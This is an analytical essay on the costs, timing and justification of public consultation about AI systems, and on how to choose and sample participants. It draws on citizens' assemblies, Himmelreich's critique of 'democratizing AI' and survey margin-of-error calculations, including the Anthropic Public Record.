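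**Briefing and translation** have some costs that are fixed and others that grow with the number of participants. Writing an explanation of how a triage tool works costs the same for 150 readers as for 150 million, but answering questions costs more as the number of readers grows. The French convention had 52 scholars on hand for its 150 members. Translating the briefing costs a set amount per language, however many people read it. But if participants write freely in their own languages, someone must also translate their answers, and that cost grows with every participant.

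Moderation is the largest item in the French budget, even though the convention's tables had no facilitators of their own. Providing a moderator for one day to every group of ten ChatGPT users would take 600,000 moderators a year, if each worked 200 days. An online survey needs no moderators, which largely explains why it is so much cheaper.

Reading the answers costs almost nothing when people choose from a list, because a computer can count them. If people answer in their own words, reading 1.2 billion answers at one minute each would keep about 11,000 people busy for a year, although AI systems can now do some of this reading.

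**Participants' unpaid time** does not appear in organisers' budgets. If OpenAI gave all its users an unpaid ten-minute survey, they would spend 200 million hours on it. The company has little reason to count those hours, so a cheap consultation can easily waste people's time on questions that have no chance of changing anything.

People also get tired of taking part. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, reviewed 56 publications and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had written some of them. One interviewee called full participation absurd, because if people had to help with every decision, "they don't have a life to live". If 20 organisations, such as hospitals, schools, banks and technology companies, each asked a resident for eight hours a year, she would spend four working weeks advising them.

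Project teams often save time by using stand-ins for the people affected. In one project that Delgado and colleagues describe, educators tried to think like children when helping to design educational AI. In another, a participant trained a model of their own preferences to vote on how to allocate resources. The model would go on voting for an unspecified time, even if the person's preferences changed. Nobody can tell whether stand-ins are right without asking the people they represent.

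These costs recur if people are to have a say after launch. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire* describes a voice-based system for reporting crises in Malawi, where the team wants community councils to oversee the data, model updates and deployment decisions. Travel, translation and payments for these meetings come to more than a typical AI development budget. The article argues that such costs belong in the operating budget, because a system that works well for two years and then collapses when governance money runs out is not a success. A single consultation before launch is much cheaper, but it covers only the system as it was then.

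### What deliberation has cost in practice

Česnulaitytė's figures come from a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The study covers 289 deliberative processes that public authorities commissioned up to October 2019. All of them chose members at random and met face to face for at least a day. The table shows four common types. The last column divides the average cost by the average number of people and by the average number of meeting days.

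| Type | People | Meeting days | First to last meeting | Average cost | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | €1,823,000 | about €1,080 |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | €67,000 | about €480 |
| Citizens' council | 15 | 1.7 | 1 week | €13,000 | about €510 |
| G1000 (a large citizens' summit) | 346 | 1.7 | 4 weeks | €72,000 | about €120 |

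The last column is rough because Česnulaitytė had cost data for only 72 processes. Some juries also ran several panels, which makes their cost per person look higher than it was. Still, the differences between types are large. A G1000 involves ten times as many people as a jury for about the same money, but its participants meet for less than half as long and vote on proposals instead of writing recommendations as a jury does. An organiser with €70,000 therefore has to choose between hearing more people and giving fewer people time to study the question.

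A hospital buying a triage tool can afford a jury, though its managers might reasonably compare the €67,000 cost with a nurse's salary. Even an assembly costs little for a company that trains foundation models. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for such a company to consult nobody, but it does justify not holding an assembly on every rule.

National assemblies differ greatly in price. Mellier and Wilson (2020), in *Getting Climate Citizens’ Assemblies Right*, compare the French convention with Climate Assembly UK, which had 108 members. The British assembly took four months and cost £520,000. The French convention took nine months and had a budget of €5.4 million, though the government later gave a different figure. Foundations provided 77% of the British assembly's money, which kept the cost to Parliament low.

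The French convention's larger budget and longer schedule gave its members more freedom. They invited experts of their choice, asked for an additional session and drew up 149 measures, some outside their original remit. Lawyers helped turn their proposals into workable legal text. The British members mainly judged options that experts had prepared, and only a subgroup of 36 people voted on some proposals. A week after the French vote, 70% of the French public had heard of the convention. Mellier and Wilson nonetheless found the British process more rigorous, with clear ground rules and facilitated discussions.

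Involve, the organisation that ran the British assembly, says a citizens' assembly generally costs between £150,000 and £750,000 (*How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?*). The price depends on the size of the group, how long it deliberates and how much of the deliberation takes place online.

Experience doesn't necessarily make assemblies cheaper. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory body, hosted the climate convention and later one on end-of-life care. The second cost about €4.7 million, according to *La participation citoyenne au Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE)* (Bilhac, 2023), a report for the French Senate's finance committee. CESE saved about €300,000 by using five of its own staff as moderators, but the cost of travel, food and lodging rose by €680,000, partly because CESE couldn't negotiate prices. The convention also occupied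 two-thirds of CESE's staff throughout.

Bilhac recommends shorter conventions, some online sessions, negotiated hotel and train prices, and training CESE's own staff to do all the moderating. The OECD also expects permanent bodies to deliberate at lower cost than one-off assemblies, because organisers learn from each round. AI companies could likewise keep a trained team and a panel ready for new questions, though a permanent panel would take up more of its members' time.

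### The cost of waiting

Assemblies take time, however much money the organiser has. CESE's next convention dealt with how children spend their days, weeks and school year. It began on 20 June with 140 people, who were due to work over seven weekends until November (CESE, 2025). The convention published its report on 23 November, after 21 days of deliberation, and by then had 133 members (Charbonnier, 2025, *Les temps de l’enfant*).

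OpenAI released GPT-5 in August of that year and GPT-5.1 in November. If the members had instead spent those five months judging the answers of OpenAI's current model, the company would have replaced it twice before they reported. On a smaller scale, Delgado and colleagues also found that participation was hard to fit into industry's rapid development cycles and academia's short projects.

But specifications can last much longer than models. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude lasted more than two and a half years, long enough for three conventions the length of France's climate convention. An assembly could easily decide in that time whether a chatbot should ever recommend a candidate, because the answer doesn't depend on which model is running. An assembly would be a poor way, though, to find out whether the latest model is too flattering.

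Open consultations, which anyone can answer, also take longer than they appear to. The British government's consultation on copyright and AI ran for ten weeks from December 2024 and received more than 11,500 responses. At ten minutes per response, one official would need more than a working year to read them. The government published a breakdown in December 2025, more than nine months after the consultation closed. Canada consulted the public on its new AI strategy for one month, October 2025, and received more than 11,000 responses.

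Drafting with outsiders can take even longer, since people have to respond to each other's changes. At the end of September 2024, the European Commission and nearly 1,000 participants began work on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI released o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 during the drafting. The code sets out what companies should do about transparency, copyright and safety, so it could still apply to models that didn't exist when work began.

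The harm from a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. Suppose a bad default setting in a chatbot wastes one minute a week for one user in a thousand. With 1.2 billion users, that adds up to 20,000 hours a week, more than twice the time 1,000 people would spend on an eight-hour deliberation. Waiting 47 weeks for an assembly to recommend a better setting would waste 940,000 hours. But if a company rushes out an equally bad setting that consultation would have prevented, it wastes the same 20,000 hours every week until someone corrects it.

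A developer can avoid much of this cost by adopting a provisional rule, consulting people while it is in force and then revising it. This works for a rule about the tone of answers on tax. It's less useful for an election, because voters cannot take back their votes if the rule proves bad. The article on Malawi distinguishes decisions that need someone to act quickly from those that only seem urgent to the people building the system. A company's launch date often only seems urgent, since the company chose it.

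### Weighing the cost of deciding against the cost of being overruled

When people are excluded from a decision, others may make one that harms them. That risk is a reason to consult widely despite costs like these, which some critics think defeat the case for broad participation. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the harm of exclusion against the costs of participation to work out how many members of a group should have to agree before it can act.

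In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they look at the choice from the position of one member. If few people have to agree, she can expect many decisions that go against her. This external cost falls as the required number rises. It reaches zero when everyone has to agree, because she can then block anything that would harm her. But the time and effort of reaching agreement rise with the required number, and rise very steeply near unanimity. For a required number k, her total cost is

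T(k) = C(k) + D(k),

where C is the expected cost of decisions that go against her and D is the cost of taking part in reaching them. The best rule is the k with the lowest total.

Suppose ten nurses have to make a year's decisions about the triage tool. Let D(k) = k², in hours of each nurse's time. Let C(k), also converted into hours, be 6 × (10 − k) for decisions about the screen layout, where being overruled is only annoying, and 16 × (10 − k) for decisions about sending patients home, where a bad rule could do serious harm.

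| Nurses who must agree | Cost of deciding | Total for screen layout | Total for sending patients home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55 | 145 |
| 3 | 9 | **51** | 121 |
| 5 | 25 | 55 | 105 |
| 8 | 64 | 76 | **96** |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The best rule requires three nurses to agree on the layout, but eight to agree before the tool may send anyone home. These numbers are invented, but it follows from the model that the more harm a decision can do to the people it overrules, the more people should have to agree to it. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should use different rules for different kinds of decision. They saw nothing special about a simple majority, which is only one possible value of k.

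Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains why unanimity is so hard to reach. When everyone must consent, each person can hold out for a larger share of the gains and has a reason to hide the least they would accept. If only eight of ten people have to agree, the others can seek agreement from someone else when one person makes extreme demands. Unanimity also becomes harder as the group grows. If each of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users held a veto, its specification would never change.

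Getting people to agree has a different cost from asking them what they think. A thousand people can fill in a survey without agreeing on anything, and the organiser can just count their answers. In an ordinary consultation, the company can overrule all of them, so by the model's standard the consultation gives them no protection, although the company may learn something that makes it choose a better rule.

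Buchanan and Tullock expect more harm from a rule that lets any single member act for the group than from leaving the decision to one decision-maker. They compare one commissioner in charge of all road repairs with a town where any resident can order repairs at public expense. The AI equivalent of that town is to let every business that builds on a model set its own rule on biological weapons. People affected by a foundation model might reasonably prefer one company to make that decision, even though they have no vote in the company.

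The model leaves out some of the main reasons for consulting people about AI. It takes the group as given, so it doesn't solve the boundary problem. It also assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side of later decisions they will be on. Each nurse may then expect to win some decisions and lose others, but a translator who competes with a chatbot already knows which side she is on. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, lasting divisions, where one group already has the advantage when the members choose the rules.

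The model also assigns no value to being heard. The hours a person spends explaining her situation to others count only as a cost, even if they change someone's mind or make it easier for her to accept a decision that goes against her. If taking part has value in itself, as the Scandinavian unions believed, the people it matters to may be willing to spend more on it than the model implies they should.

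## Deciding whether broad consultation is justified

An organiser who can afford a consultation still has to decide whether it is a good way to settle the question. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He would rather make government agencies and other executive bodies more democratic. He has five objections to broad and direct participation: no demand for legitimacy requires it, it duplicates existing institutions, it uses resources in ways that create injustice, it brings moral oversights of its own, and it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt it.

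Two papers from a 2024 conference on AI ethics reply to him. In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that not everyone needs to take part, but want representative groups to have real power. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman argue that affected people should have a voice even when it doesn't improve the system. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

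### Whether AI needs a mandate of its own

As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct Himmelreich's argument about legitimacy, participation needs justification because it is expensive and slow and may produce worse-informed decisions. Coercion could justify it, as could pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these by itself. A court could already send people to prison before it adopted software to help with sentencing. The court needs a democratic mandate, but if it has one, it doesn't need a separate one for using the software.

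This fits a hospital's triage tool quite well, since emergency departments made some patients wait longer than others before they had ranking software.

Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it so heavily that nobody in a modern society can opt out. But nobody can opt out of electricity or accounting either. The argument may justify public control of AI as a whole, but it doesn't help anyone decide which systems to consult people about. Their reply on pervasive effects is better, because a developer has to define what counts as a fair result, and an institution that adopts the system adopts that definition too. They don't contest Himmelreich's claim about cooperation.

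Wielinga and Buijsman offer a stronger counterexample: search engines and social media, whose influence depends on their algorithms and wasn't previously held by an older institution. A general chatbot resembles a search engine in this respect. Wielinga and Buijsman also point out that officials often introduce algorithms without any political decision, as a 2021 study of Dutch municipalities found. An elected town council may never have considered the software that town staff use to check benefit claims.

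So the objection fails for products that create a new kind of influence. It holds for older institutions, but only if someone accountable to the public has decided to use the system.

### Duplicating the law

Himmelreich also considers wider participation redundant because it overlaps with existing governance. Citizens of the European Union, for example, already vote for the governments and parliament that made the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so it isn't obvious why anyone should consult them again.

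Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a law settles only the questions it addresses. Suppose a law required all AI-generated text to carry a watermark. It wouldn't follow that voters had approved of employers replacing translators with AI systems that watermark their output. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that if a law explicitly allows or forbids something, in principle nobody needs to consult further, unless the lawmakers neglected the interests of an affected group.

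The watermark example is convincing, but what a law leaves out isn't always a gap. Legislators often leave a matter to private choice on purpose, such as whether a bakery buys a machine that does a baker's work. Wielinga and Buijsman would require further democratic decisions only where a system has a dominating influence on people, meaning that it shapes what they can do and they have no control in return. They admit it is unclear how severe this influence has to be.

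Redundancy is a good objection to broad consultation when an existing body has already dealt with the specific question. For instance, a hospital whose patients' council already reviews new equipment doesn't need a second panel to review an AI triage tool.

### Who can afford to take part

The objection about resources is harder to answer. Participation takes time, money, connections and the freedom to organise, and the people who suffer most from injustice tend to have the least of these. If well-off retirees fill most of the seats, they shape the rules for everyone else and make those rules appear to have public approval.

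Wielinga and Buijsman share this concern and add another from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who compares some kinds of inclusion to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. The people an institution has excluded then have to do the work of correcting it. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them mainly about governance, such as whether to use a system and on what terms. Helping with design takes more work, and more of the benefit is likely to go to others.

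Sometimes these measures aren't enough. Many people affected by an unemployment benefits system are unable to work, and may be unable to take part in a panel for the same reasons. Wielinga and Buijsman think it is unfair to ask for participation that cannot be effective. Officials should then find out about people's needs in other ways, such as informal conversations. Where people can take part, these other methods should only supplement their participation.

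Paying participants and selecting them carefully addresses much of the objection, but it still applies in full to an open call for comments, which is cheap to run and attracts people with time to spare. It also applies to consulting people about every system, because someone who claims benefits, has poor credit and lives in a heavily policed area is subject to more of these systems than most people and would receive more invitations.

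### What participants overlook

Himmelreich calls broad participation "morally myopic" because the public also overlooks things. A panel that judges a chatbot's answers on elections will probably think about voters and candidates, but is less likely to think about the workers who rated the answers or the miners who extracted the lithium for the hardware. Maas and Moreno Inglés, who favour participation themselves, criticise the literature on it for paying too little attention to this side of AI production.

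In the essay *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann responds to the complaint that democracies often make poor decisions. Zimmermann says democratic institutions are very imperfect, but control by corporate boards and tech elites is worse. This is a good argument against letting a company decide alone, but it doesn't answer Himmelreich, who wants better public bodies to decide.

Discussion may help somewhat. *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* (Lin, 2024) cites studies suggesting that citizens' juries and similar panels can overcome some individual biases. But people can discuss a question thoroughly and still forget those who aren't present. This objection is therefore still a reason to protect some rights whatever a panel decides, and to have someone check whose interests the panel has missed.

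### The wrong remedy for injustice

Calls to democratise AI often begin with an injustice, such as hiring software that discriminates. Himmelreich's last objection is that democracy isn't equipped to correct it. According to Lin, he relies on two thin accounts of democracy, as competitive elections and as a fair way of adding up preferences. Neither includes a standard for judging which results are just, and under majority rule the people who suffer discrimination can lose the vote.

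Lin considers deliberation by representative groups more promising. Wielinga and Buijsman expect a process that effectively represents oppressed groups to help reduce such injustices, but concede there may be better ways to do so.

A widely used algorithm gave Black patients in American hospitals less help than they needed. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered this in 2019 by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' health records. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A panel of patients could hardly have noticed this, but they could have said whether extra care should go to the sickest people or to those whose future bills it would reduce most.

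Himmelreich is therefore right about errors that nearly everyone would condemn once they knew about them. An audit is a better way to find these than a consultation. He is less convincing when people disagree about what a good result would be. In 2019, for example, two citizens' juries in Britain considered how to balance an AI system's accuracy against the ability to explain its decisions.

### Better decisions, fair treatment and private power

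People who want more participation don't all want it for the same reason, and the amount they should ask for depends on the reason.

One reason to consult the people affected by an AI tool is that it leads to better decisions. For example, nurses may know which patients tend to play down their pain, while the engineers building the tool may not. If that is the goal, the organiser can stop once new participants have nothing to add, which might happen after a few dozen interviews. If experts or an audit would improve the tool more, the organiser should use them instead.

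Fair treatment is another reason, and Wielinga and Buijsman think it matters more. They draw on research on legal procedures, which found that people care about having a chance to speak and about whether the authorities seem willing to consider their needs, even when the result goes against them. Their closest evidence on AI is a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues with software that divided goods within a group. Explaining how the software worked didn't make people think it was fairer, but letting them try other divisions, discuss them and depart from the software's recommendation did, although 80% of the groups left the division unchanged. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that participants may just have realised the software had already found the best division.

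They take their idea of domination, influence without any control in return, from the political theorist Iris Marion Young. They conclude that preventing domination requires representing the affected groups, especially those with little power elsewhere, and that decision-makers have to give those groups' views due weight.

The court research supports individual hearings better than it supports public panels. In court, a person speaks about her own case. A panel doesn't give that chance to a patient whom the triage tool sends home, even if one of its members shared her age and sex. A right to ask a doctor to reconsider would help her more. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, which favours indirect democratic oversight, warns that wider participation could be costly and burdensome, but suggests that AI systems could let people contest decisions much more directly. Fair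 treatment may therefore require an appeal open to everyone and only a small panel to help write the rules.

The third reason is to limit private power. Zimmermann objects that a few mostly American companies control AI while many other people bear the risks, according to re:publica's *#rp26 speaker Annette Zimmermann* (2026). Maas and Moreno Inglés compare a developer to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects have no guarantee that good treatment will continue. A company that can choose whom to invite and which suggestions to accept has as much power after the consultation as before, however many people take part.

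Under one proposal, the law would require an independent person or body, trained in involving stakeholders, to take part in the design process. Developers would have to disclose what participants said and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. If the reason for consulting people is to limit a company's power, the process needs more authority rather than more participants. A regulator able to block a harmful product would limit that power far more than a survey of all the company's users.

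### Leaving the decision to legislatures, regulators and courts

Democratic institutions already have that kind of authority. A legislature can bind a company that refuses to consult anyone, and voters can remove the legislators. Regulators can demand documents that no citizens' panel would see. One injured person can sue without first persuading a majority.

These institutions can also require public participation. In 2019, San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors banned the police from using facial recognition. The Board made that decision itself, but its ordinance, which Lin discusses, says that the city should decide on surveillance technology "only after meaningful public input has been solicited and given significant weight". Similarly, a Dutch municipality could require its council to approve any algorithm that affects benefits, which is close to what Himmelreich recommends.

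Lin doubts that legislatures and regulators are enough, because they act slowly, often lack technical expertise, and may serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. Lin cites research showing that American policy favours industry and people with the highest incomes over the middle and working classes. A consultation run by an AI company doesn't avoid industry influence either, since the company organises the process.

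Often no law addresses the question, or the law leaves the choice to companies. Under the AI Act's introductory text, providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and organisations using high-risk systems "could" do so "where appropriate". As Maas and Moreno Inglés observe, this makes participation more or less voluntary. Governments can also withdraw rules. In January 2025, President Biden's successor revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, one of the government initiatives Lin listed.

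A further difficulty is that AI products cross borders. The US Congress can pass laws for OpenAI, but it isn't accountable to ChatGPT's users in India or Kenya. Their own governments can regulate the product locally, though a small country may have little influence over how the company trains the model. Maas and Moreno Inglés expect the EU's AI Act to have at least some effect elsewhere, because the EU is too large a market for most companies to ignore. People outside the EU would then be affected by rules they had no vote on. A company can consult people in many countries more easily than a legislature can, although nothing obliges it to act on the answers.

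Even a good law leaves many design choices to the developer, such as what a chatbot mentions first when a user asks about a candidate. Legislators could not write a rule for every answer, and they probably shouldn't try to prescribe how chatbots describe candidates, because the government would then be regulating what voters hear about its own opponents.

### When to consult widely, narrowly or not at all

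An organiser should first check whether the law has already settled the question and whether a test or an audit could answer it. If neither is the case, the following conditions can help the organiser decide whether broad consultation is justified.

- Leave the decision to an elected body if people cannot avoid its effects and a mistake could do serious or lasting harm, or if a rule would be useless unless every company followed it. The body must cover most of the people affected, be able to act in time and have no strong interest of its own in the answer.
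- Consult widely if the question depends on values that people disagree about, the effects spread through a whole society, and no suitable public body has decided. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), likewise consider democratic processes particularly valuable for decisions with systemic effects on society. The organiser must also be genuinely willing to choose either way.
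- Consult narrowly if the effects fall mainly on people the organiser can identify, or if the answer depends on what particular people know. The developer need not run the consultation. Moats and Ganguly, in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025), reviewed an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part, and encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the industry.

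If an elected body ought to decide but hasn't, a company can consult people about a cautious provisional rule and give legislators the results.

A hospital deciding whether its triage tool may send patients home should consult narrowly. Medical safety law sets limits, and testing can show how often the tool misses a heart attack, but the hospital must still decide how much risk to accept in return for shorter waits. It can put that question to emergency nurses, local family doctors and recent patients, including some who find it hard to speak up for themselves. It should pay the patients it consults and let anyone the tool sends home ask to see a doctor. It does not need to survey the whole town. But if a national health service wanted to impose the tool on every hospital, patients could no longer avoid it by going elsewhere, and the legislature or a minister who answers to it should decide.

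A company should consult widely before deciding whether its chatbot may recommend a candidate. The effects reach people who never use the chatbot, and voters can reasonably disagree about whether giving a recommendation to a user who asks for one is help or interference. Elected politicians should normally settle a question this important, but they have too much to gain from the answer. They could still require companies to publish their rules for answering election questions and let outside researchers test them, because that favours no party. Until the consultation is over, the company should keep declining to recommend anyone.

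An AI developer should hold separate consultations for different countries. A panel of Americans could reasonably decide how a chatbot answers questions about American elections, but not how it answers questions about Indian elections.

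## Choosing whom to ask

Organisers can rarely consult everyone, so someone has to choose whom to ask. Four common methods are to invite anyone who wants to answer, to draw a representative sample that matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region, to ask organisations to send delegates, and to seek out the people the system affects most. The table applies these methods to the hospital's triage tool.

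| Choice | What it gets right | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | Anyone can speak, including people with a problem the hospital had not thought of | Patients who never hear about it, have no spare time or expect nobody to listen |
| Representative sample | The hospital cannot pick friendly participants, and the result is close to what the town thinks | Small groups, such as patients with a rare heart condition, who may supply one member or none |
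| Delegates from organisations | Delegates know the subject and can follow it for years | Patients whose illness has no association, and members who disagree with their leaders |
| The people most affected | Participants know the harm at first hand | The many people with a smaller stake, and affected people the hospital overlooked |

An open call tends to miss the worst-off, although it is the method most easily mistaken for asking everyone. Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, observes that educated, tech-savvy people often dominate participatory projects because they are easier to reach. An open call is still a good way to find out about problems. If one nurse reports that the tool ranks diabetics too low, that is useful to the hospital even if she is untypical, but the hospital can't tell from the replies how many people agree with her.

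Delegates' views carry more weight if the people they represent can replace them. Members of a nurses' union elect its officers, but a charity for heart patients may appoint its spokesperson without a vote by patients, so the hospital should ask her how she knows what patients want.

### How many people a sample needs

A random sample differs from the population partly by luck. The margin of error is the range within which its result is likely to lie from the population's, counting chance alone. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is

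margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of people in the sample and p is the share who give a particular answer. The 1.96 is there because about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, and the square root is the standard error. Pollsters normally set p at 0.5, which gives the widest margin. For 1,000 people, the square root is 0.0158 and the margin is 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points.

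Population size affects the margin of error only if the sample includes a large part of the population. A simple random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of ±3.1 points for West Virginia and would give the same for ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. In a town of 2,000, the margin would be about ±2.2 points.

Extra precision is expensive because halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, notes that going from 1,000 people to 2,000 reduces the margin by only about one percentage point.

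Small groups are where a sample of 1,000 fails. A group that makes up 1% of the public will supply about 10 members, which gives a margin of ±31 points. If five of the ten object to a rule, the share of the whole group that objects could be anywhere from about a fifth to four fifths. To get the margin for this group down to ±5, the organiser needs

n = 0.25 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 384

members. Without targeted recruitment, that means asking some 38,400 people.

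### Errors that numbers do not cure

The formula assumes that everyone in the sample answers, but most people don't. In a June survey described in Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 3,488 of the 4,069 panel members selected completed the survey, a response rate of 86%. But the surveys used to recruit the panel had a response rate of only 12%, 74% of those invited to the panel agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. A July poll described in AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) had an overall rate of 7.4%.

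These are careful surveys, and a low response rate doesn't by itself make a result wrong. But the result will be biased if the people who answer differ from the rest on what the organiser is asking about, and a larger sample won't correct that.

Two huge surveys on Covid-19 vaccination went wrong in this way in 2021. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared them with official records in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. About 250,000 Facebook users a week answered one of the surveys. In April, it was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people would have been, and by May it overstated the share of American adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. The other, a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers per round, overstated it by 14 points. An Axios–Ipsos panel of only about 1,000 people was off by 4 points, and its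 margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

Bradley and colleagues explain this with a formula for the total error:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

N is the population and n the number of people who answer. σ measures how much opinions vary and is about 0.5 when people split evenly. ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person took part, and in a true random sample it is close to zero. With 250 million adults and 250,000 answers, the square root is about 31.6, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of almost 16 percentage points. Unlike the margin of error, this error grows with the population if ρ and n stay the same.

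In India, too, a larger survey was less accurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares an online survey with a median of 25,000 respondents to a designed survey with 2,700. The average error was 37% for the online survey and 14% for the designed one.

Researchers can correct some of this by weighting, or counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population. The share of adults without a college degree in the Facebook survey was nearly 20 points too low, and its weights didn't adjust for education. But the Census Bureau weighted for both education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Weighting only helps with traits that researchers have measured, and only if the people who answered think like people of the same age, race and schooling who didn't answer.

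A survey leaves out people who don't speak the languages it is offered in, and weighting the responses cannot correct for their absence. Pew recruited extra Asian adults for its June survey but interviewed only in English and Spanish, so an immigrant who speaks only Vietnamese could not have taken part. *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), an experiment on group decisions, used a "representative" sample of adult English speakers.

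Online surveys also miss people without internet access. Gallup advises against using volunteer online panels to study groups such as elderly people on low incomes. Pew interviewed 126 people by telephone, and Ipsos gives tablets and internet access to panel members who have none at home. Both methods cost more than sharing a link to an online survey.

### The Anthropic Public Record

Anthropic has run one of the largest surveys of public opinion on AI, the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for it in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the first results in June. The survey included people who don't use AI, whereas Anthropic's earlier study of 81,000 people covered only Claude users.

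For 51,993 people, the simple formula gives a margin of error of ±0.43 percentage points. Anthropic reports a national margin of ±0.6, which is larger mainly because of weighting, and margins between ±2.6 and ±9.1 for individual states.

Suppose half of all adults have a degree, but 800 of a survey's 1,000 respondents do. To correct this, the researchers count each graduate as 0.625 of a person and each non-graduate as 2.5. Half of the result now depends on just 200 people, so chance differences in who those people are affect it more. Researchers usually measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640, so the margin of error grows from ±3.1 to ±3.9 percentage points. Real surveys lose about as much. In one January survey of 1,144 people, AmeriSpeak, a panel run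 by the research organisation NORC, reported ±3.9 points where the simple formula gives ±2.9.

The Public Record needed heavy weighting because of its design. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and 500 in a few small ones, to get separate results for each state. California has more than 65 times Wyoming's population but had at most about eight times as many respondents, so in the national figures each respondent from California has to count at least eight times as much as one from Wyoming. The published margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points is what a simple random sample of about 27,000 would give.

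Weights within a state also affect its margin of error. Alaska had the smallest sample, 232 people against a target of about 1,000, but Wyoming had the widest margin, ±9.1. A simple random sample of about 116 people would give the same margin, so the weights in Wyoming must have been very uneven.

A survey this large does help with small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the public would supply about 520 respondents, giving a margin of error of ±4.3 points by the simple formula, or about ±6 if weighting widens the margin as much as it does nationally. But an occupation that employs one American in 5,000 would supply only about ten respondents, and the margin would again be ±31 points.

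These margins may also be meaningless. YouGov's panel is made up of people who volunteered to join, and AAPOR says that a margin of sampling error applies only when everyone has a known chance of selection. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes AAPOR's guidance to avoid claims of "representativeness" for volunteer panels, but Anthropic calls its survey nationally representative. AAPOR's code does allow measures of precision for such samples if the researchers describe the model behind those measures and how they tested its assumptions. Anthropic's appendix lists the quotas and weighting variables but describes no such model.

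The survey could be biased if its panel has too many AI users, because the weights adjust for state, age, gender, education and race, but not AI use. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worry that AI will cause job losses, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. If the panel's share of daily users were ten points too high and its share of non-users ten points too low, the national figure of 64% would be 1.6 points too low. That error is nearly three times the published margin, and surveying more volunteers from the same panel wouldn't reduce it.

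Errors of this size are too small to reverse the largest differences. Only 15% of respondents trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trust independent experts. But the figures for the federal government (20%) and for state and local government (19%) are too close to show which the public trusts more.

### Random selection or the people most affected

Some researchers doubt that a cross-section of the public is the right group to ask. Meg Young (2025), in *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People*, argues for starting with those a system is most likely to harm because of their identity, job or income. They neither represent everyone nor claim to, but they can point to specific changes that will, in her view, also protect everyone else. Random selection risks diluting their concerns with the opinions of people who have little at stake.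 Young admires the scale of forums that Meta and Stanford organised with thousands of participants from around the world, but she thinks projects like these often remain very abstract.

A town-wide survey can dilute the objections of a small group. Suppose the triage tool asks patients to describe their symptoms aloud and often misunderstands people with a speech impairment, who make up 1% of the town. If all of them object and 70% of everyone else approves, 69.3% of the town approves, and the hospital would conclude that the public was content. A perfect count of every resident would give the same figure, so sampling error is not the cause.

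The case for random selection is also strong. A lottery prevents both the hospital and campaigners from filling the panel with people who agree with them. If the hospital chooses the "most affected" instead, someone has to decide who they are, and the all-affected principle doesn't help because it includes nearly everybody. The people most affected may also want something that harms others. Heart patients might reasonably ask the tool to put every case of chest pain first, which would make a child with a broken arm wait longer. A random sample would probably include parents as well as heart patients.

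Whom to ask depends on the question. People with a speech impairment are best placed to say how the voice system fails and what would fix it, and a poll of the town would add almost nothing. How long other patients should wait so that the tool misses fewer heart attacks is a question about sharing a burden, and everyone who might bear it has a claim to be heard. For a chatbot's answers on elections, I expect random selection to be the main method, because every voter has a stake and the political parties are the best-organised groups involved.

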